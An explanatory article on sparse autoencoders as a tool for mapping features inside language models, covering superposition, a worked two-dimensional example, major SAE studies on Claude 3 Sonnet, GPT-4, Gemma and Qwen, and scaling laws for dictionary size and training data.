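# Scaling feature discovery in language models, and what an incomplete feature map can show

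## What a feature map is and how a sparse autoencoder makes one

A feature map of a language model is an inventory of the concepts that the model represents internally, such as French text, a famous bridge, or a mistake in a line of code. Developers train a model by adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts text well, but the weights come without labels, so researchers have to recover the inventory afterwards. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Since 2023 the field's main tool for it has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the internal states of the model under study. The resulting maps have grown from thousands of entries to tens of millions, but all of them are incomplete.

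### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. An activation with D numbers is a point in a D-dimensional activation space.

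Part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because this function acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to hope that each neuron represents one thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that there is no such reason for the residual stream, because anyone could scramble its coordinates, undo the scrambling in the weights that read from it, and get an equivalent model.

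Even individual neurons mostly can't be described by a single label. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Towards Monosemanticity*, along with a neuron from their own small language model that becomes active on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

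### Two hypotheses about how models store concepts

If single neurons are the wrong unit, the usual candidate to replace them is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation that the model itself represents. Most work on feature maps rests on two hypotheses about features.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents features as directions in activation space, so an activation is a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. Their evidence for the weak version includes the success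 of simple classifiers that detect a named concept from the activations. They also cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. A space with D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with D. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other. Levine (2026) illustrates this in *Math for AI safety* with five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a readout along either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens.

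Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They gave a small network five synthetic features and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present in most examples, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The researchers added that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

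Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since features that outnumber the neurons cannot each have their own, but there are other possible explanations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features. Some later studies also dispute that neurons are as mixed as this account implies.

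Some uses of the method depend on the hypotheses more than others. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are actually composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says the method can be useful even if superposition turns out to be false. That seems right for detecting or changing a behaviour, but a statement about how many features a model has assumes that there are definite features to count.

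### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, every activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large unknown set, and the task is to find the set. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap approximation to it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, in the following form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into $F$ numbers:

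$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those numbers:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an activation with $D$ numbers, and $F$ is usually much larger than $D$. Each of the $F$ units is a latent, and $f_i(x)$ is the value of latent $i$ on this token. A latent is active if its value is above zero. The vector $w_i$ holds the encoder weights of latent $i$, and the number $b_i$ is its bias, which shifts the threshold at which it becomes active. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's direction in activation space, $c$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Double bars denote the length of a vector, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the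 average over the training activations. Training determines $w_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$, the weight on the sparsity penalty.

The first term in the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages using many latents or large values. Without its factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent's value and lengthening its direction to match, which would leave the reconstructions unchanged.

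To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text and collect activations from one place in the model; Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. The language model's weights stay fixed. Researchers don't supply a list of concepts, and no part of the loss refers to meaning. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is active and writes a description. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, graded such descriptions by having a language model predict a latent's values on further text from the description alone, then correlating the predictions with the true values. For the first five latents at one layer of a small model, the scores ranged from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a latent that responded to the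 number 5 and more weakly to personal names. A feature map is the set of latents together with their descriptions, and either can be wrong.

Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful methods of dictionary learning, partly because of scale and partly because they worried that such methods might extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is only about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues report that whether it holds empirically is still an open question.

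As a side effect, the L1 penalty pulls the values of active latents towards zero along with those of inactive ones. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on every token and sets the rest to zero; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the $k \times B$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so that complex tokens can use more latents than simple ones. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), gives each latent a learned threshold below which its value is zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. Once trained, a BatchTopK SAE also uses a threshold, but a single one for all latents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*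 (2026), this keeps a token's latents from depending on the rest of its batch.

### One token worked by hand

Take an activation space with two dimensions and three features, with the invented labels "French", "legal" and "question". Let their directions have length 1 and lie at 120° to one another, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also use as an example:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

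Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these directions, uses them in its encoder too ($w_i = d_i$), and has zero for every bias and offset. A token whose only active feature is French, with strength 2, has the activation $(2, 0)$. The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero. The decoder then returns $2 d_1 = (2, 0)$, so it reconstructs the activation perfectly even though the SAE has three features in two dimensions.

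If a token from a French contract has the French feature at strength 2 and the legal feature at strength 1, its activation is $2 d_1 + d_2 = (1.5,\ 0.866)$.

| Latent | True strength of the feature | Encoder output before ReLU | Value of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Legal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $1.5\, d_1 = (1.5,\ 0)$. The reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce, is $(0,\ 0.866)$, and its squared length is 0.75. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.15, so the loss on this token is 0.90.

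The legal latent points in exactly the right direction, but it stays at zero because interference from the French feature lowers its readout by as much as the legal feature raises it. The legal information is left in the reconstruction error, so anyone who looked only at the active latents would conclude that the token had nothing to do with law.

The example also shows why sparsity matters. Latent values of $(2, 1, 0)$ would rebuild the token exactly, but so would $(3, 2, 1)$, since the three directions add up to zero. With more directions than dimensions, there are always many combinations that give the same activation. The penalty favors the first combination here, because it is 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The penalty does not always help. If all three features are present at equal strength, the activation is $(0, 0)$, the same as for a token with none of them, so no decoder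 of any kind can distinguish the two tokens.

### Measuring an SAE

The dictionary size, or width, of an SAE is its total number of latents, $F$. It was 3 in the example and 33,554,432 in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. By that test, about 65% of the largest SAE's latents were dead, leaving roughly 12 million alive. A latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens would probably be counted as dead too, because a sample of that size is unlikely to include it.

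L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. On Claude 3 Sonnet it was below 300, out of millions available. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and the sums run over a sample of tokens. A score of zero means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the mean. For the French contract token alone, and with the mean at the origin, the figure would be $1 - 0.75/3$, or 75%. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for all three of their SAEs. A figure for explained variance means little without the L0 beside it, because an SAE that may use more latents per token can rebuild more.

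### Why a latent is not yet a feature

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) distinguishes a feature, which is a concept the model really operates on, from a latent, which is a learned direction that may encode one. Much of the literature doesn't make this distinction. Templeton and colleagues call the SAE's latents "features", and so does *Position* (2025), which reserves "concept" for the meaning. This is partly because "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, which they conceded was slightly circular.

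The difference between latents and features matters most for counting. Researchers choose the dictionary size before training, so it measures nothing about the model. It limits how many distinct features an SAE can list, according to the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). The number of alive latents does depend on the model's activations, but it is not a count of features either. Several latents may cover one feature, as when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting). A latent may also blend several features or correspond to nothing the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite a caution from Google DeepMind's release of its Gemma Scope SAEs that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. Likewise, finding 12 million alive latents in an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet neither confirms nor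 rules out that the model represents 12 million features.

### Three ways a map can be partial

A feature map can lack a dedicated latent for a concept the model has demonstrably learned. The map's coverage is the share of the model's known concepts that have a dedicated latent, and measuring it requires a list of concepts from a source other than the SAE.

Every SAE in use also has some reconstruction error, and the map leaves out whatever the model represents in the unexplained part of the activation. An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss many rare features, because a feature present on one token in ten million adds almost nothing to the total variance.

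Lastly, a map can omit whole parts of the model. An SAE describes only the part its training activations came from. Templeton and colleagues examined the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, because it took less compute to work with than an MLP layer and seemed likely to hold abstract features. Gao and colleagues used one layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. A larger dictionary at either layer would not show what the model computes only elsewhere. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs on every layer and sub-layer of two smaller open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. But as of January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues knew of no public attempt to cover every vector space in a model.

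## Demonstrations: from a one-layer transformer to production models

The earliest evidence that feature maps describe something real came from demonstrations, in which researchers train an SAE, pick a few latents, and test whether each one behaves as its description predicts. If even one latent passes, such latents exist, whatever the rest of the dictionary is like. Two Anthropic studies established this approach, one on a tiny language model in 2023 and one on a commercial model in 2024.

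### A model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP, trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". A model this small probably has fewer features than a large one, so a small dictionary that takes little compute to train might contain most of them. Only the output step follows the MLP, so a latent's effect on the predicted next token is almost linear and easy to determine. The researchers conceded that this simple structure could make their results less likely to hold in deeper models.

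The researchers trained SAEs on the MLP's activations for 8 billion tokens, with dictionaries from 512 latents (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of their analysis concerns one run with 4,096 latents. In that run, 168 latents were dead over 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. They set both groups aside, so their findings about the typical latent exclude 11% of the dictionary.

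### The Arabic-script latent

One of the latents they followed in detail responds to Arabic script, which is a convenient test case because a computer can recognise the script from its character codes. They gave each piece of text $s$ a score

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when $s$ is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the dataset as a whole. With this score they could check two properties separately. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the latent is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the latent is active when the concept is present.

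The latent is highly specific to Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens on which it is active, about 600 times its share of the training data (0.13%). This share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5.

The latent's sensitivity was weaker. In a random sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent was active instead each time. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the latent usually responds only to the second. Over 40 million tokens, its correlation with the Arabic score was 0.74. If this latent alone were used to detect Arabic, its strong activations would rarely be false alarms, but it would miss a good deal of ordinary Arabic.

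The researchers then set the latent to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. When they held it at its highest observed value after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, the model produced text that fitted the latent's description. An SAE learns only from activations, not from their effect on the output, so nothing in its training forces a latent's effect to match the text that activates it. The match is therefore good evidence that the model uses the direction, and that the SAE didn't just pick up a pattern in the text.

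The researchers could not have shown the same thing with any single neuron. At least 27 neurons contribute appreciably to the latent's direction, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, then trained a separate SAE on it. The best-matching latent in the second SAE had a correlation of 0.91 with the original.

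Similar tests of latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) gave correlations of 0.80, 0.55, and 0.38 with the corresponding scores. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low figure for base64 mostly to the score, which also flags other strings such as hexadecimal numbers. They may well be right, but then a low correlation in this test could result from either a poor latent or a poor score.

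### Blinded ratings

To assess the other latents, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Many neurons seem to respond to one thing when judged only by the passages that activate them most, so the sample drew evenly on eleven ranges of activation, from just above zero to the maximum. Jermyn scored 412 ranges from 162 latents and neurons. The score reflected how confident he was in the explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the passages and the effect on the output. The team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

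That is a very large gap, though it rests on one person's judgement. The gap was smaller in an automated test, where Claude predicted from a description of a latent or neuron which tokens that unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The method could still have failed on large models, either for engineering reasons or because large models work differently. Templeton and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer and used a scaling-law analysis to choose how long to train the largest.

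| Latents | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones. The researchers expected better training to reduce the proportion of dead latents.

The team could not use character codes to tell whether a passage was about neuroscience or a bridge, so it used a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge specificity. For each of four latents, Claude scored how well the latent's description fit the highlighted text in about 1,000 passages where the latent was active.

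| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The concept is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the words around it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

In this method, the judge sees only text on which the latent is active, so a description that is much too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues point out the same weakness in an earlier scoring method. In their example, a unit is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" still gets a high score.

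### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best known of the four latents comes from the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones also occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the description, but gave lower scores to weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the decline, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish them: activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, the SAE may separate features imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the description may be slightly wrong.

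The team found sensitivity harder to measure, because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to produce. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. This latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary on every sentence. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Both results indicate that the latent tracks more than the words "Golden Gate".

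The researchers then steered the model by setting a latent to a chosen value during its computation and observing how the output changed. When they held the Golden Gate latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge in an answer that did not include one without steering.

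Steering supports the descriptions here for the same reason it did for Arabic script. The team wrote the descriptions from passages where the latents were active, then intervened in conversations where they were inactive, so the effects were not guaranteed to match the descriptions. But ten times the maximum activation is far outside normal use. The experiment shows that this direction can push the output towards the bridge, but not how much the model relies on it at ordinary strengths.

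### The code-error latent

To look for something more abstract than a bridge, the team searched for latents active on computer code, where correctness can be defined precisely. One latent in the smallest dictionary was active on a short Python function that added two numbers, `left` and `right`, but misspelled the second as `rihgt`.

They narrowed the description by testing other inputs. The latent was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on an English request for directions containing the same misspelling, so it was not a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero and on a function call with an invalid argument, so it was not limited to typos in code. In passages from the dataset, it was active on array overflows, writes to a null pointer, false assertions such as `1==2`, and programs that exited with an error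 code.

Steering worked in both directions:

- With correct code in the prompt and the latent at three times its maximum, Claude produced an error message for an error that did not exist.
- With the misspelled function in the prompt and the latent at minus five times its maximum, Claude gave the answer 3, which the code would have returned without the bug.
- With the same negative setting and one extra Python prompt marker at the end, Claude rewrote the function without the misspelling.

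The researchers call the last result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt. The negative settings also warrant caution because a ReLU latent is never below zero, so no text could put it at minus five times its maximum.

A third latent, for functions that perform addition, is supported by evidence from normal operation as well as from steering. It is active on the name of a function that adds, and on a function that only calls another function that adds. When Claude works through code that involves addition without steering, the latent is among the ten with the largest estimated contribution to the output. When the researchers steered it to five times its maximum, Claude read a function that multiplied 1 by 2 and reported that it returned their sum, 3.

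The same dictionaries contain latents related to deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and dangerous weapons. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from their existence, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Even a perfectly honest model trained on novels would presumably need some representation of deception.

### Growth since 2024

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Their main advance was keeping latents alive. In their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to model whatever the rest of the SAE fails to reconstruct. Only 7% of latents were dead at the end of training, by the ten-million-token test that Anthropic had used. That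 left about 15 million alive, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size.

Since then the work has mostly grown in other directions, covering more layers, more models and larger models. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents in total, which works out to only about 75,000 latents per SAE on average. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, also lists releases from EleutherAI, Apollo Research, Goodfire and several individual researchers.

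In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor that covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer, and residual-stream SAEs with about a million latents at four layers of each model. The suite also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so their latents describe a step of computation instead of a state.

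Alibaba's Qwen Team followed in May with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models. The release works out to 544 SAEs with about 37 million latents in total and at most 131,072 in any one SAE. The team reports that almost all of the SAEs have a negligible number of dead latents. In one demonstration, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the latents by their activation on the faulty answer and found a strongly active one for Chinese. After they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English.

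A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described SAEs for three Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions. The "millions" is again a total across many small dictionaries, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The paper also gives too little evidence to call the features "interpretable". It measures how well the SAEs reconstruct activations and preserve the model's performance, but leaves broader tests of interpretability, including automated labelling, to future work.

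Its steering experiment does include a useful control, a random latent. The researchers looked for a latent that would make the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. With the latent they chose, Qwen3-4B's refusals of unsafe prompts in one test set rose from 69% to 95%, and its refusals of safe prompts rose from 3% to 52%. With the random latent, refusals of unsafe prompts fell to 2%. Steering in an arbitrary direction can therefore change a model's behaviour drastically, so a steering result supports a latent's description only if the output changes as the description predicts.

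Other groups have applied the method to much larger models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two open SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the company later collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and used the results to steer the model while it was reasoning.

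Anthropic's own research moved towards studying whole computations. *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is a single dictionary trained on all the MLPs together. It then traces how the transcoder's latents affect one another on a given prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

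| Dictionaries | Part of the model | Latents per dictionary | Alive | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues: one-layer transformer | MLP | 512 to 131,072 (main run 4,096) | 96% in the main run | Pages for browsing latents |
| Templeton and colleagues: Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | 98%, 65%, 35% | Pages for browsing latents |
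| Gao and colleagues: GPT-4 | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | 16 million | 93% | Viewer for the latents; code; weights of SAEs for GPT-2 small |
| Gemma Scope: Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer and sub-layer | About 75,000 on average | – | Weights |
| Llama Scope: Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer and sub-layer | About 33,000 or 131,000 | – | Weights |
| McDougall and colleagues: Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer and sub-layer | About 16,000 to 1 million | – | Weights |
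| *Qwen-Scope*: seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer | About 33,000 to 131,000 | Nearly all | Weights |
| He and colleagues: Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Three sites per layer; for 8B, the residual stream at nine layers | About 16,000 or 65,000 | – | Weights promised in June 2026 |

As of late 2026, the largest published dictionary still appears to be the one with 33.6 million latents that Anthropic described in May 2024, though OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 has more alive latents. Both dictionaries were trained on proprietary models, so outsiders can browse the latents but cannot repeat the experiments. The widest downloadable dictionaries in the table have about a million latents, roughly a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's largest.

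In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire notes that GPU memory limits dictionary size. Lower-precision arithmetic made it possible to fit an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU.

### Hand-picked latents and random ones

The famous examples are all hand-picked. Bricken and colleagues state that they "cherry-picked" their four latents to be easy to analyse, and that most others, such as one for text about fantasy games, would be hard to test with a simple score. Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate latent and its three companions because their interpretations were straightforward, and add that these four do not represent the dictionaries as a whole. For refusal, He and colleagues tried several candidates and kept the one that steered best. This selection doesn't weaken the claim that such latents exist, but it means that the 98% specificity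 of a strongly active Arabic latent is not a reliable estimate for other latents.

Templeton and colleagues also tested random samples, which avoid this problem. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the latents. Random latents also scored higher than random neurons on the specificity rubric. The latents were not simply copies of neurons. In a random subset of the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

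These results support the claim that a typical latent is easier to describe than a typical neuron. They are weaker evidence that most latents are interpretable in absolute terms, because a latent could be easier to describe than a neuron and still have a poor description. Jermyn's ratings are more direct evidence about absolute interpretability, but for a one-layer model.

Even a random sample of latents cannot show that a dictionary is complete, because it contains only what the SAE has already found. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs "completely miss out on some features" that wider SAEs capture, and they list measuring how much is missing as an open problem. Templeton and colleagues did not establish that the code-error latent covers every kind of error, and they suspect that other latents represent other kinds.

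## Scaling sweeps: how recovery grows with dictionary size, data and compute

To estimate how much a dictionary misses, researchers have trained many SAEs and measured how much reconstruction improves as the dictionary, the data or the compute grows. The curves are smooth and useful for planning training runs, but reconstruction is a poor guide to the number of features found.

### Fitting a curve to many SAEs

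In a scaling sweep, researchers vary one quantity across runs, hold the others fixed, and fit a curve to the results. The curve is usually a power law, $y = a x^{-b}$, in which every doubling of $x$ shrinks $y$ by the same factor. Halving the error $y$ takes four times as much of the resource $x$ when $b = 0.5$, but about a thousand times as much when $b = 0.1$.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) applied the method to SAEs for a small four-layer transformer. For activations of a fixed size, the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. The same amount of compute can therefore train a large SAE for a few steps or a smaller one for more steps. The team trained SAEs with many combinations of size and training steps and looked for the lowest loss at each amount of compute.

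Templeton and colleagues repeated the sweep on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best split between latents and training steps at each compute budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and steps also grew as power laws, but the number of latents grew somewhat faster. The best dictionaries at larger budgets therefore had slightly less training data per latent. The researchers caution that this trend may change at higher budgets.

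Templeton and colleagues used these curves to choose the training length of their largest SAE, but most of its latents still ended up dead, so minimising the predicted loss doesn't guarantee an efficient use of latents. They call the loss a useful proxy because dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. Anthropic had warned in the earlier study that the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and "may break down at sufficient scale".

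### The GPT-4 law

Gao and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to SAEs for GPT-4. One used the lowest error for each compute budget, as Anthropic's had. They considered this approach hard to justify, because the useful product of training an SAE is its latents, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower error more easily whether or not its latents are any better. For the other curve, they trained each SAE until it stopped improving. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, the error followed

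$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation, so $1 - L$ is the explained variance. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, the irreducible error, depends only on $k$. With 32 active latents the formula becomes

$$L \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

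For a dictionary of 16.8 million latents, the first term is 0.10 and the total is 0.30, so the SAE would explain 70% of the variance. Doubling the dictionary removes only about 11% of the first term. Halving that term takes about 71 times as many latents, or 1.2 billion, which would raise the explained variance to 75%. Under this formula, the explained variance cannot exceed 80% at any dictionary size.

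Compute grows faster than the dictionary because larger SAEs also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Compute scales with tokens times latents, so it grows roughly as $n^{1.65}$, and the 71-fold larger dictionary would take about 1,100 times the compute. This extrapolates far beyond any existing SAE, and the researchers point out that the data exponent cannot hold forever, because if tokens keep growing more slowly than latents, the average latent eventually gets almost no training signal.

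They had not expected the irreducible term, but including it made the curves fit substantially better. One explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. Raising $k$, the number of active latents, from 32 to 128 lowers the term only from 0.20 to 0.18.

The "irreducible" floor applies only to the dictionary sizes and training methods in the sweep. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every direction in the space. Such a dictionary would be useless as a feature map, so an SAE that got below the floor would not necessarily give a better map.

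### Fresh data and repeated data

In most sweeps, more training also means more varied data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied the amount of training and the variety of data independently. They wanted to know whether an SAE could train repeatedly on a smaller stored set of activations, or buffer, because storing a full set takes so much space. One activation from the residual stream of Llama-3.1 8B takes 8 KiB, so 1.28 billion of them take 9.5 TiB.

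They trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on layer 15 of the model. The grid covered four dictionary sizes (16k, 32k, 64k and 128k), three training budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations), and eight buffer sizes for each budget, or 96 runs in total. The buffers ranged from the size of the full budget, so that every activation in training was new, down to 1/128 of it, which the SAE went through 128 times.

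Explained variance rose quickly with buffer size at first, then levelled off. Beyond that point, repeated activations worked nearly as well as new ones. The table below gives the results at the largest budget. Its last column lists the smallest tested buffer within 0.005 of the best result and the next size up.

| Dictionary size | Best explained variance | Gain from doubling | Distance below 0.760 | Buffer needed (activations) |
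|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.653 | – | 0.107 | 20–40 million |
| 32k | 0.681 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 40–80 million |
| 64k | 0.703 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 80–160 million |
| 128k | 0.720 | 0.017 | 0.040 | 160–320 million |

Koriagin and colleagues fitted all 96 runs with one formula:

$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

EV is the explained variance, $D$ is the dictionary size and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of training activations. $E_\infty$ is the EV that the SAE would approach with unlimited latents and data. The second term is the penalty for a finite dictionary, and the third is the penalty for finite data. The fitted values are $E_\infty = 0.760$, $A = 0.328$, $\alpha = 0.486$, $B = 0.440$ and $\beta = 0.477$. They reproduce the measured results if $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions.

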